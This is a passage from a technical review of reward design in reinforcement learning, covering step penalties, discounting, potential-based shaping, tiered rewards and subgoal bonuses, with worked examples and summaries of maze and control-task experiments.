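which depends on n. On the 60-state chain with γ = 0.95, a shift of −1 lowers the value of the first correct move by about 19, but lowers the last one, into the goal, by only 1. The constant shift is a special case of potential-based shaping, which Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had already linked to initial values. As Müller and Kudenko note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using the same shift for the final reward can change which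 policy is best.

A step penalty does no harm if reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, because it just favours shorter routes. It becomes a problem when episodes can also end in other ways.

### Where the mechanism is missing

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO have no table of optimistic values, so they don't favour untried actions. If every episode reaches a 200-step time limit, an undiscounted penalty of −1 per step gives each episode a return of −200. Once the baseline predicts this return, the penalty gives the agent no more reason to change its policy than a goal reward would.

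There may be a brief exception at the start of training. If the baseline network still predicts about 0, all the actions the agent has tried look worse than expected and lose some probability to untried actions. This resembles the effect of optimistic initial values, but it disappears as the baseline learns to predict the negative returns.

Once a policy-gradient agent starts to reach the goal, the penalty makes training favour shorter episodes, because an episode of 120 steps returns −120 and one of 180 steps returns −180.

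A step penalty can change which policy is best only if episodes can end early, so that the penalty stops when the agent succeeds. If a robot has to balance for exactly 1,000 steps, a penalty of 1 per step lowers every policy's return by 1,000, and the best policy stays the same. A Q-learning agent might still explore better because its initial values are optimistic, but a policy-gradient agent gets no lasting benefit.

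### What the penalty adds without discounting

As on the small grid, only the step penalty favours reaching the goal in fewer steps when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the step penalty and the goal reward make the same policy optimal in any task that ends only at the goal.

The choice of γ also affects which route the agent treats as faster. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes either 2 or 20 with equal probability, an average of 11. With γ = 1, the step penalty gives −10 for the reliable route and −11 for the variable one, so the agent takes the reliable route. With γ = 0.9 and a goal reward, the reliable route is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the variable one is worth (0.9 + 0.9¹⁹)/2, or about 0.52, so the agent takes the variable route.

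Koenig showed that this holds in general. Maximising a discounted goal reward is equivalent to minimising the number of steps with a risk-seeking preference, because finishing a few steps early raises the return more than finishing the same number of steps late lowers it. A discounted step penalty has the same bias, because its values are the goal-reward values rescaled. An agent minimises the average number of steps only if the penalty is undiscounted.

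### When ending early pays

With a constant penalty, the agent's return is higher the sooner the episode ends, whether or not it has reached the goal. Suppose there is a pit 3 steps from the start, the goal is 30 steps away, and either one ends the episode. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 1, walking into the pit gives a return of −3 and reaching the goal gives −30, so the best policy is to walk into the pit. The lava in the small grid had the same effect on an agent in the cell below it.

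To prevent this, the pit needs an extra penalty p large enough that

−3 − p < −30

so p must be greater than 27. The start is not the most demanding state, however. If the goal lies in the opposite direction, an agent at the edge of the pit is 1 step from the pit and 32 from the goal, and p must be greater than 31 to turn it round. A designer who checks only the return from the start could miss this.

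With γ = 0.95, later penalties count for less. The route to the goal has a return of −15.7 and the route to the pit −2.9. The extra penalty for the pit comes on the third step, where it is multiplied by 0.95², so it has to be greater than about 14.2. Another option is to give a bonus for reaching the goal instead of adding a penalty for the pit. Without discounting, any bonus above 27 would be enough. With γ = 0.95, the bonus would have to be about 57 because it comes 30 steps into the episode.

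In a discounted task, a total penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for falling into the pit always stops the agent from preferring the pit to a route to the goal. This equals the discounted sum of a penalty of 1 per step for ever, which is 20 at γ = 0.95, so the pit is as bad as never finishing and any route to the goal is better. The step penalty then again matches the goal reward, which gives nothing for the pit. When γ = 1, no single pit penalty works for every task, because it has to exceed the number of steps the agent could avoid by falling in.

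Positive rewards can cause the opposite problem by keeping the agent from finishing, as they could on the chain. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. It affects agents with a high discount factor that learn from human trainers, who tend to give more positive rewards than negative ones.

### Traps that do not end the episode

In *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2000) studied tasks with traps, such as staircases for indoor robots and steep slopes for outdoor ones. A robot that falls down one may be unable to continue, but the task need not end there. They considered tasks where reaching the goal matters most and speed comes second. If some plan is certain to reach the goal, an undiscounted step penalty guarantees that the best plan is also certain to reach it. Neither a discounted step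 penalty nor a discounted goal reward guarantees this.

Suppose a safe route takes 30 steps, while a shortcut takes 5 steps with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot trapped for ever with probability 0.1. The returns are as follows:

| Reward | Safe route | Shortcut | Better return |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Goal reward, γ = 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.73 | shortcut |
| Step penalty, γ = 0.95 | −15.7 | −6.1 | shortcut |
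| Step penalty, γ = 1 | −30 | −∞ | safe route |

With discounting, being trapped for ever brings a total penalty of only 20, so a 10% chance of it is worth taking to save 25 steps. Without discounting, the penalty grows without limit, so even a tiny chance of being trapped rules out the shortcut.

Moving γ closer to 1 helps, but the value needed depends on the task. The safe route has the higher return here only if γ²⁵ is greater than 0.9, so γ must be above about 0.9958, and the common choice of 0.99 is too low. If the chance of being trapped were 1%, γ would have to be above about 0.9996.

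The guarantee depends on the trapped robot continuing to receive the step penalty. Many simulators end the episode when a robot falls, which stops the penalties and makes falling attractive when they are undiscounted. Leaving the fallen robot in place until a time limit is better, but the limit has to be long enough. With a limit of 200 steps and γ = 1, the shortcut has an expected return of 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−200) = −24.5, which is still better than the safe route's −30. The agent would choose the safe route only if the limit were more than 255 steps.

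An undiscounted step penalty is also no use when some risk of being trapped is unavoidable. If every route has at least a small chance of ending in a trap, every route has an expected return of −∞, whether the risk is 1% or 99%. The designer then has to set a finite penalty for being trapped, and so decide how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

Koenig and Liu's *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2002) presents the problem as one for reinforcement learning as well as planning. Both papers describe the Selective State-Deletion Method, which removes the problem for standard planners. A learning agent faces a further difficulty because it doesn't know where the traps are. With optimistic initial values, it tends to try each action at least once, including the step over the edge of the staircase. In a simulator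 that step only ends the episode, but it could destroy a real robot.

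## Theory of subgoal and state-by-state rewards

An agent gains nothing by going in circles under a uniform step penalty, but it can when subgoals or single states have their own rewards. On the 60-state chain, a subgoal reward of −0.6 kept the agent stepping back and forth for ever, and finding the safe limit required a calculation from the exact distances. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gave a formula for extra rewards that are safe in any task.

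### The shaping theorem

The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward on top of the task's own:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever scores the designer picks, the best policies with the extra reward are the same as the best policies without it. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, with the usual discounting:

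[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the episode ends at sₙ and the potential there is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero and the total is the same. The shaping therefore changes the return by an amount that depends only on the agent's starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

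This is also why an agent can't gain by going round a loop. Suppose γ = 0.95, a subgoal has a potential of 1 and the states next to it have a potential of 0. Stepping onto the subgoal gives a shaping reward of 0.95. Stepping off gives −1 one step later, which is discounted to −0.95, so the round trip adds up to zero. With a plain bonus of 1 for each arrival, an agent that went back and forth forever would collect a discounted total of 10.26. If the potentials are negative, a single lap can give a positive total shaping reward, but it also delays all the later shaping rewards, and the extra discounting cancels the gain exactly.

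The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, including, as Müller and Kudenko point out, in the last state of an episode that runs out of time. Suppose γ = 1, the goal reward is 1 and the cell beside the goal keeps a potential of 2 at the time limit. An agent that waits in that cell until time runs out gets 2 − Φ(s₀) from shaping, while an agent that enters the goal gets 1 − Φ(s₀) in total, so waiting gives the higher return. The proof also requires the shaping to use the same γ as the task and, if γ = 1, every episode to end.

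*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other way of changing the rewards, apart from simple rescaling, can make a worse policy the best one in some task. A designer who knows the task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

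Shaping of this kind lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so it leaves the action gap unchanged. If it speeds up learning, it must do so in another way. The clearest case is a potential equal to V*(s), the return that the best policy obtains from s. The expected shaped reward is then zero for the best action and negative for any other. An agent that maximised only its expected next reward would act perfectly, so the subjective discount is zero.

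A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues suggested building potentials from rough estimates of distance or from subgoals. The theorem guarantees that even a bad estimate leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee how long learning takes.

### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Wiewiora showed that in Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values and leaving the rewards alone.

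A single update shows how this works. Take an agent whose estimate for a move is 0.20, with a reward of −0.04, a best Q-value of 0.80 in the next state and γ = 0.9. Let the potentials of the two states be 0.3 and 0.5. Shaping adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15 to the reward, so the difference between the target and the old estimate is

−0.04 + 0.15 + 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.63

Without shaping, but with the potentials already in the table, the two Q-values are 0.50 and 1.30, and the difference is

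−0.04 + 0.9 × 1.30 − 0.50 = 0.63

Both tables change by the same amount at every update, so they always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any selection rule that depends only on the differences between those actions' Q-values therefore gives each action the same probability with either table. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest Q-value, taking it except for occasional random moves, and the common rule that converts the differences into probabilities.

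Wiewiora concluded that a designer who keeps values in a table might as well use the potentials as the initial values. He also warned that everything Koenig and Simmons had proved about initial values applies to shaping. If the potentials make these values too low, the search for the goal can take exponentially long.

For example, suppose the 60-state chain has γ = 0.95 and a step penalty of 1 for every move but the last. If every state before the goal has a potential of −20, each move but the last earns a shaping reward of 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1, which cancels the penalty and leaves only a goal reward of 20. This has the same effect as filling the penalty table with −20, so the agent walks at random.

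### When shaping gives the wrong signal

Müller and Kudenko worked out what a shaped reward must look like for an agent to benefit from it early in training. Suppose every entry for the current state and the next one still has its initial value, Q_init. The target for an ordinary move is then R′ + γQ_init, where R′ is the task's reward plus the shaping reward. The entry rises if

R′ > (1 − γ)Q_init

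and the agent will then tend to repeat the move. If R′ is smaller than this, the entry falls and the agent tries something else. Useful shaping should therefore put R′ above the line for moves to a higher potential and below it for moves to a lower one.

With a goal reward and a table of zeros, the agent sticks with a good move if F is positive for that move. With a penalty of 1 per step and potentials between 0 and 1, F cannot be more than 0.95, so R′ is negative for every ordinary move and the agent drops even a good action after one try. Step penalties and shaping can therefore work against each other, because a step penalty speeds up learning by sending the agent on to untried actions, whereas shaping is most useful when the agent sticks with the first good action it finds.

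Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state that does not end the episode:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ)

This raises the reward for each ordinary move by b. If r is the task's reward for such a move, setting b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r removes the mismatch, and the agent responds to the sign of the original F. For a step penalty of 1 and a Q-table initialised to zero, b is 1, which at γ = 0.95 means lowering all the potentials by 20. The same constant turned the step penalty into a goal reward, but it does no harm here if the original potentials are a good guide, because the agent no longer depends on the penalty to explore.

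The constant has a cost at the end of an episode, where the potential has to stay at zero. The last move earns an additional

b/(1 − γ) = Q_init − r/(1 − γ)

The target for this move includes no next state's value, so the entry rises only if the shaped reward exceeds Q_init. (Müller and Kudenko use (1 − γ)Q_init here too, which seems to be a mistake.) With a goal reward, r is 0, so the additional amount is just Q_init and doesn't change which endings look good. With a step penalty of 1 and γ = 0.95, every ending earns an extra 20, including running out of time.

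Even with the right constant, small improvements in potential can have the wrong sign. If a move raises a positive potential by δ, the shaping reward is

γ(Φ + δ) − Φ = γδ − (1 − γ)Φ

which is negative if δ is less than (1 − γ)Φ/γ. Suppose the potentials on the 60-state chain rise evenly from 0 at the start to almost 1 beside the goal, a rise of 0.017 per move. At γ = 0.95 this is large enough only up to a potential of about 0.32. Over roughly the last two-thirds of the way, each move towards the goal earns a negative shaping reward. A move away earns an even lower one, but an agent with a table of zeros will abandon the correct action for an untried one.

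For negative potentials, small steps backwards wrongly earn a positive reward if δ is less than (1 − γ)|Φ|/γ. In both cases, mistakes are more likely where the potential is far from zero, which is near the goal for positive potentials and far from the goal for negative ones. Müller and Kudenko state the reverse, which contradicts their own inequality for positive potentials.

They avoid the problem by making the potential grow exponentially. If each move towards the goal multiplies the potential by more than 1/γ, the shaping reward is positive however large the potential already is. On the chain, a potential that rises from 1 to 32 grows by about 6.1% per move, just above the 5.3% needed at γ = 0.95. Sowerby and colleagues had similarly argued that subgoal rewards must increase towards the goal by enough to overcome discounting.

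### Tests of the matching condition

Müller and Kudenko tested the condition on a grid with γ = 0.95, using a potential based on the distance to the goal, which is a perfect guide on that grid. With a goal reward and initial values of −1, 0 or 1, Q-learning found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant b matched the initial values. The matching values of b are −0.05, 0 and 0.05 respectively, so a mismatch of 0.05 per step was enough to stop Q-learning from finding the best policy in that time.

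With a penalty of 1 per step, again only the matching constant led to the best policy, and it did not do so reliably. Some of the five runs converged very quickly. Others kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time, as expected given the bonus of 20 for any ending. Some runs with the wrong constant also began to improve near the end, which Müller and Kudenko attribute to the optimistic initial values that a step penalty creates.

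They then trained a deep Q-network on two standard control tasks, with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. Untrained networks mostly gave Q-values between −1 and 1, so the choice of b depended mostly on the step reward and hardly on the initial values.

In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it and gets +1 for every step until it fails. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to upright. The condition gives a b of about −1. All the tested values of b at or below zero led to faster learning and a better policy than training without shaping, with little difference between them. With positive values, performance stayed close to zero.

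In Mountain Car, the agent got −1 per step and the potential was the car's speed. Speed is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction. The condition gives a b of about 1. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and it learned the best policies with b = 1. Unlike on the grid, the runs did not get stuck on the time limit.

The deep-learning results support the sign of the correction in both tasks, but only the Mountain Car results give much support for its size. They also limit the first rule, because cancelling the step penalty in Mountain Car improved the final policy once the agent had a reasonable potential to follow.

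### Rewards in tiers

Potential-based shaping assumes that the task already has a correct reward. Zhou and colleagues looked for a correct reward that a designer could write down without knowing how the environment works. In the basic version of Tiered Reward there are three kinds of state: obstacles and goals, which both end the episode, and background states. The rewards must satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

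The middle term is the return from wandering the background for ever. Hitting an obstacle must be worse than that, and reaching the goal better.

With such a reward, no other policy dominates the best one by doing at least as well on goals and obstacles at every moment and better at some moment. The proof compares reaching the goal at step t with reaching it one step later. The delay changes the return by

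γᵗ[r_background − (1 − γ)r_goal]

which is negative because of the right-hand inequality. In the same way, hitting an obstacle one step later raises the return because of the left-hand one. If some policy dominated the best one, it would reach the goal sooner or more often, hit obstacles later or less often, or both, without losing on either count. Each of these differences raises the return, so it would have a higher return than the best policy, which is impossible.

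The usual rewards for the small grid satisfy both inequalities at γ = 0.9, since −0.04/(1 − γ) = −0.4 lies between −1 and +1. The rewards of −1, −0.9 and 0, which led the agent into the lava, do not, because −0.9/(1 − γ) = −9 is below −1. The 90.5% of random rewards that had the right order but produced a dominated policy must all have broken one of the two inequalities.

However, the theorem excludes only policies that are clearly inferior. A fast policy with some risk of lava and a slow one with less risk can both be undominated, and which one the agent learns still depends on the exact reward values.

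With more than three tiers, each tier covers a stage of the task, such as having collected two flags out of four. All rewards are zero or negative, and a single step in one tier must cost more than staying in the next tier up for ever. Zhou and colleagues set the goal's reward to 0 and work down from there:

rᵢ = rᵢ₊₁/(1 − γ) − δ

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, six tiers have these rewards:

| Tier | Reward per step | Return from staying for ever | Rise to the next tier |
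|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 (goal) | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | −0.01 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.11 | −1.1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −1.11 | −11.1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −11.11 | −111.1 | 10.00 |
| 1 | −111.11 | −1,111.1 | 100.00 |

Here, 90% of the increase comes between the lowest two tiers, whereas Sowerby and colleagues had advised a gradual increase towards the goal. In both proposals, rewards rise and stay negative before the goal, but the proposals solve different problems. Sowerby and colleagues' program had access to every distance on the chain and had to keep all rewards between −1 and 1. Tiered Reward has to work without any distances, so it must stop the agent from dropping to a lower tier however many steps that would save.

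A designer who knows the distances can use much smaller differences in penalty between tiers. Suppose the only shortcut passes through tier 4 for one step and then reaches the goal, while the route that stays in tier 5 takes six steps with a penalty of 0.01 each. The discounted penalties on the longer route total 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵), or about 0.047. A penalty of 0.05 in tier 4 would be enough to rule out the shortcut, compared with 0.11 in the table. These reductions multiply over several tiers.

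The steep slope also causes numerical problems. Deep learning usually needs rewards in a small range, and scaling the table to fit between −1 and 0 would leave a penalty of only 0.00009 in tier 5. At γ = 0.99, with nine tiers and δ = 5, the penalty for a step in the lowest tier is about 10¹⁴ times the penalty in the tier below the goal. Zhou and colleagues used γ = 0.5 in their deep-learning experiments to reduce the problem.

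The argument for more than three tiers is also less complete than the three-tier proof. It treats all higher tiers as goals and lower ones as obstacles. In the theorem, goals and obstacles end the episode, but an agent in a slippery environment can fall back out of a higher tier.

Good tier rewards can also make poor potentials. If the designer adds potential-based shaping to a step penalty of 1 and uses the table's rewards as potentials, a move that stays within tier 2 earns 0.9 × (−11.11) + 11.11 − 1 = 0.11, which is positive even though the agent has made no progress. A move that stays within tier 1 earns about 10. If the agent's value estimates start at zero, it keeps repeating whatever it tried first, which explains why this combination learned far more slowly than the step penalty alone in Zhou and colleagues' flag-collecting task.

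### Subgoals the agent can reach only once

A subgoal reward can safely be positive if the agent can collect it only once per episode, because the agent cannot go back and forth for more. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) calculated how much such subgoals help. They measured computation in sweeps of value iteration, which updates the value of every state at once from the values of its neighbours. They assumed that moves were deterministic, values started at zero and all subgoals had the same reward.

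With a goal reward alone, value spreads back from the goal by one state per sweep, so the agent can follow the values from the start once the number of sweeps equals the distance to the goal. If the agent has to pass through every subgoal in a fixed order, the number of sweeps falls to the longest gap between consecutive subgoals, counting the start and goal as subgoals. On the 60-state chain with a one-time reward at every third state, the number of sweeps would fall from 59 to 3, and the agent would still take the shortest path.

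These bonuses don't follow the potential formula, but they are safe because the layout ensures that the agent collects all of them on every route to the goal. The result also limits the second rule, that subgoal rewards should rise towards the goal, because equal rewards are enough here. On the real chain, the designer would have to give each bonus only once and record in the state which ones the agent has collected.

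A sweep needs a complete model of the task and involves no exploration, so the result is limited as direct evidence about learning by trial and error. Zhai and colleagues therefore also ran Q-learning in small mazes. In a maze with a single route, all 100 trained agents reached the goal after 36 episodes with subgoal rewards, compared with 10 with the goal reward alone. In a maze with three routes behind locked doors, rewards for picking up keys and opening doors led to 90 successes after 40 episodes, compared with 3 with the goal reward alone.

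They also varied the rewards in a small Pac-Man game, with 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The win rates show the difference between food pellets, which the agent can eat only once, and survival, which it can collect on every step:

| Extra rewards | Wins after 1,000 episodes | Wins after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 93.6% | 97.9% |
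| 1 per pellet, 1 per step survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding pellets saved a lot of training but made little difference to the final result. With the survival reward, the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, left food uneaten and eventually got caught.

When there are several routes to the goal, subgoal rewards can lead the agent to take a longer one than necessary. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a maze where the shortest route took 12 steps and a longer one passed through more locked doors. Each key or door gave a reward of 2, and γ was 0.9. With a goal reward of 10, the trained agents settled on a 24-step route and collected 12 points from subgoals. With a goal reward of 1,000, they averaged 12.2 steps.

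Discounting explains the difference. A goal reward of 10 is worth about 3.1 after 12 steps and 0.9 after 24, so the short route gains only 2.2, less than the extra keys and doors add. With 1,000 at the goal, the gain is about 225. The agents learned to reach the goal about equally quickly with either reward, and almost all succeeded after 150 episodes. But with 1,000 at the goal, they still took 19 steps on average after 750 episodes and came close to the shortest route only after about 1,550.

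The theorem for several routes requires the goal reward to be small enough, compared with the subgoal rewards, that the agent heads for the nearest subgoal. But at γ = 0.9, the range of allowed ratios, as printed, is empty unless subgoals are at least 22 steps apart. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this maze, and the evidence for the trade-off comes from the experiments.

For subgoals the agent can visit repeatedly, Zhai and colleagues recommend rewards that are small compared with the goal reward. They point to the rewards OpenAI used to train agents for the computer game Dota 2. Winning was worth 5 and destroying a tower was worth between 2.25 and 4.5, while gaining gold, which happens constantly, was worth only 0.006. The rewards for the first three levels of tower were 2.25, 3 and 4.5, in line with the second rule, but the reward for the fourth fell back to 2.25.

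### Optimising the reward for informativeness

Like Sowerby and colleagues, Devidze treats reward design as an optimisation problem, but also limits how many states have a reward, to keep the reward function simple enough for a person to check. The designer starts with a reward that is correct but slow to learn from, usually one given only at the goal, and looks for one that speeds up learning.

The method needs a number for how informative a reward is. For each state s and each wrong action a, let Δ(s, a) be the loss from taking a under the original reward, counting everything that follows. Let Δₕ(s, a) be the same loss under the new reward, counting only rewards up to h steps ahead. One of Devidze's measures is

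I = −Σ max(0, Δ(s, a) − Δₕ(s, a))

summed over states, wrong actions and several horizons, for example h = 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The score is zero if every mistake shows its full cost at each of these horizons, and negative if some of the cost appears only later. Like the subjective discount, it measures how far ahead an agent has to look, but it adds up the shortfalls over all states.

Potential-based shaping with Φ = V* has the highest possible score. A wrong action lowers the first reward by its full Δ, and every correct action after it has an average reward of zero, so the loss is the same at every horizon. But this puts a reward on almost every state. Devidze therefore limits the rewards to, say, five states besides the goal. For a given set of states, finding the most informative rewards is a concave optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve. The program chooses the states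 one at a time, always adding the one that improves the score most.

The constraints ensure that any policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the original one. This guarantee is weaker than that of potential-based shaping, which keeps all the original best policies. The extra freedom allows most states to have no reward. For large tasks, the program can group similar states and design rewards for the groups.

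Like Sowerby and colleagues' program, this one needs the transition probabilities and the best policy in advance. That is reasonable when a teacher already knows the solution, as in an educational game, but not for most robots. Devidze also developed a version that recalculates the rewards as the learner's policy changes, and another in which the agent learns its own extra rewards and adds bonuses for exploration. Only this last version works without an expert.

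Devidze's measure also leaves out the initial values, although they can determine whether the agent benefits from an informative reward. Müller and Kudenko ran Q-learning on a 25 × 25 grid with Φ = V*, the shaping that scores highest on this measure. With initial values of −1 or 1, the agent had still not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With zeros it learned quickly but took a long time to become stable, because untried actions looked as good as correct ones. The best initial value they report is 0.01, but this may be missing a minus sign. They explain that correct actions should turn out slightly better than expected, which only fits a value just below zero.

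## Experiments in simulated mazes and control tasks

Much of the theory concerns agents that store their values in a table. Researchers have also tested step penalties, subgoal rewards and dense rewards on agents with neural networks, in simulated mazes and simple control tasks. In a simulation they can change only the reward and repeat the training many times, so they can attribute differences in learning to it. Each study covers only a few tasks, often built around a single difficulty, so these experiments can show that an effect exists and help explain it, but they can't show how common it is in larger tasks.

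### Resets and step penalties in Mountain Car

The resetting study by Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn tests the first rule indirectly. If a step penalty makes an agent explore better, other aids to exploration should help less.

In the Mountain Car task, the valley was extended on the side away from the goal, moving its left edge from −1.2 to −1.7. The car started at −0.5. The extension acts as a trap and makes the goal much harder to find by chance. Before each action, the program sent the car back to the start with a small fixed probability.

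Resets sped up learning under the +1 reward but made little difference under the −1 step penalty. Very frequent resets harmed learning under the +1 reward, because the car could not build up momentum, and made it slightly worse under the step penalty. On the standard track, where the car reliably found the goal by itself, resets did not help with either reward.

The first rule predicts this pattern. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn attribute it to the signal that the penalty gives on every step, but the experiment doesn't rule out optimistic initial values, which would explain the result equally well.

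The experiment also doesn't measure how much faster agents learn with the step penalty than with the goal reward. The researchers tuned the learning settings separately for each reward, and the learning rate they chose for the step penalty was 40 times the one for the goal reward. The results therefore allow fair comparisons only between reset rates under the same reward.

Under a goal reward, learning is also delayed because value spreads back slowly from the goal, and their experiments with a table of Q-values isolate this delay. The agent moved at random throughout training on a 120 × 120 grid, so nothing it learned could improve its exploration. Resets still sped up learning by more than they sped up a random walker's arrival at the goal. They cut out long, roundabout routes, and value spread back to the start in fewer episodes along the shorter routes that remained. A step penalty directly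 helps only with finding the goal, not with spreading value back from it.

### A penalty that stopped exploration

A badly placed penalty can stop an agent from exploring at all. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen found this in a maze called MysteryPath (*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, 2026). An invisible path leads from the start to a visible goal, and a step off the path sends the agent back to the start. Each episode lasts at most 128 steps and has a new path, which stays the same until the episode ends. A good agent tries a tile, remembers whether it was safe, and retraces the known part of the path each time it is sent back.

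The experiments used six kinds of agent, all trained with PPO. Five had networks with a memory, two of them older designs (GRU and LSTM) and three newer (RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2). The sixth had no memory. Each combination of agent and reward had ten training runs of 20 million steps.

The basic reward was +1 for reaching the goal. A second version also subtracted 1/128 for every step off the path. In some runs the agent also received an exploration bonus. One such bonus, E3B, is larger for observations that differ from those earlier in the episode. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of the tests. The last two columns give results for dense rewards, one for progress along the path and one for returning to familiar tiles.

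| Agent | Goal reward | Off-path penalty | Off-path penalty and E3B | Progress reward | Revisit reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

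With the penalty and no bonus, every kind of agent ended at zero. For most of the training, a typical agent never fell and every episode ran to the time limit. The agents' moves were still very random, but they stayed on tiles they had learned were safe. An untrained agent falls often and seldom reaches the goal, so PPO at first learns mainly that leaving the safe tiles lowers the return. Once the agent stops leaving them, it can't find the rest of the path.

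Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall. Strictly, this is true only if the agent already knows the path, since otherwise it must sometimes fall to find it. But the penalty for a fall was small compared with the reward for reaching the goal. By the end of training with E3B, GatedDeltaNet fell 7 times per episode and reached the goal in 63% of episodes. Its average reward per episode, before discounting, was therefore 0.63 − 7/128, or about 0.58, compared with 0 for staying on safe tiles.

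The agents could avoid this penalty by not exploring, but that wouldn't let them avoid a uniform step penalty. With a penalty of 1/128 for every step, an agent that stayed on safe tiles until the time limit would lose 1 in total, the same as an agent that kept falling. So the experiment is evidence against penalising exploratory moves, and doesn't contradict the first rule. Malegaonkar and colleagues did not try a uniform penalty in this maze. It would probably have helped PPO little before the first success, because all failed episodes would have had the same return.

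Exploration bonuses restored learning. Besides E3B, the researchers tried NovelD, which gives a bonus only on the first visit to a place in an episode, and only if that place is less familiar than the previous one. Over all steps, E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet reached 0.58 with E3B and 0.59 with NovelD. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to outweigh the penalty. However, NovelD concentrates its bonuses on a few steps, so they may well have outweighed the penalty on the steps that led somewhere new.

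They also report that the agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while those with a bonus first reached it within 10,000. In several runs with a bonus, the first success came in under 450 steps, before the first training update. The bonus can't have changed the agent's behaviour by then, so it's unclear why the agents without one never reached the goal by chance too.

A similar penalty did no such harm in a second maze, MemoryS13, where the agent must look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and pick the matching object at a fork. The penalty was 1/845 per action, where 845 steps is the time limit. GRU, LSTM and RetNet had success rates of about 0.50, the same as guessing, with or without the penalty. GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but these differences are small compared with the spread between runs.

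The paper attributes the contrast to the lack of a way to avoid the penalty by staying put in MemoryS13. But its appendix describes a "done" action there that carries no penalty, so an agent could have avoided the penalty by repeating it. A more likely explanation is that the reward is easier to find in MemoryS13. An agent that walks to either object at random receives +1 half the time, and the penalties for a walk of 20 moves total only about 0.024. Exploring therefore brings a net reward on average from the beginning, while in MysteryPath an agent may fall many times before it receives any reward.

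### Rising rewards in tiers

The main experiments on the second rule, that subgoal rewards should rise towards the goal, use Tiered Reward. In this scheme, each stage of a task has its own penalty per step, and the penalties shrink as the agent advances. Zhou and colleagues first tested it with Q-learning on Flag Grid, where the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. Moves succeed 80% of the time and are random otherwise. The number of flags collected defines the tier, and the goal is the sixth tier.

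One experiment compared the tier rewards with a plain penalty of 1 per step and a reward of +1 at the goal, and with the same step penalty plus potential-based shaping that used the tier rewards as potentials. When the agent's table of values started at zero, it learned fastest with the tier rewards. Learning with the shaped version was orders of magnitude slower than with the plain step penalty, although the shaping used the same information about the flags as the tier rewards.

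This happens because, with tier rewards as potentials, even a wasted move earns a positive reward, about 110 before the first flag at γ = 0.9 and the paper's setting of δ = 0.1. The agent's value table started at zero, so the agent kept repeating whatever it had tried first and made progress only through random slips. The tier rewards themselves don't cause this problem because they are all negative before the goal.

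They then repeated the test with very high initial values, such as 100,000, chosen to be optimistic for the shaped version too. It did much better, but the tier rewards were still the fastest. The shaping was also weaker than it needed to be. If the potential had been the number of flags collected, a wasted move would have earned −1 or slightly less, and initial values of zero would have been optimistic even with shaping.

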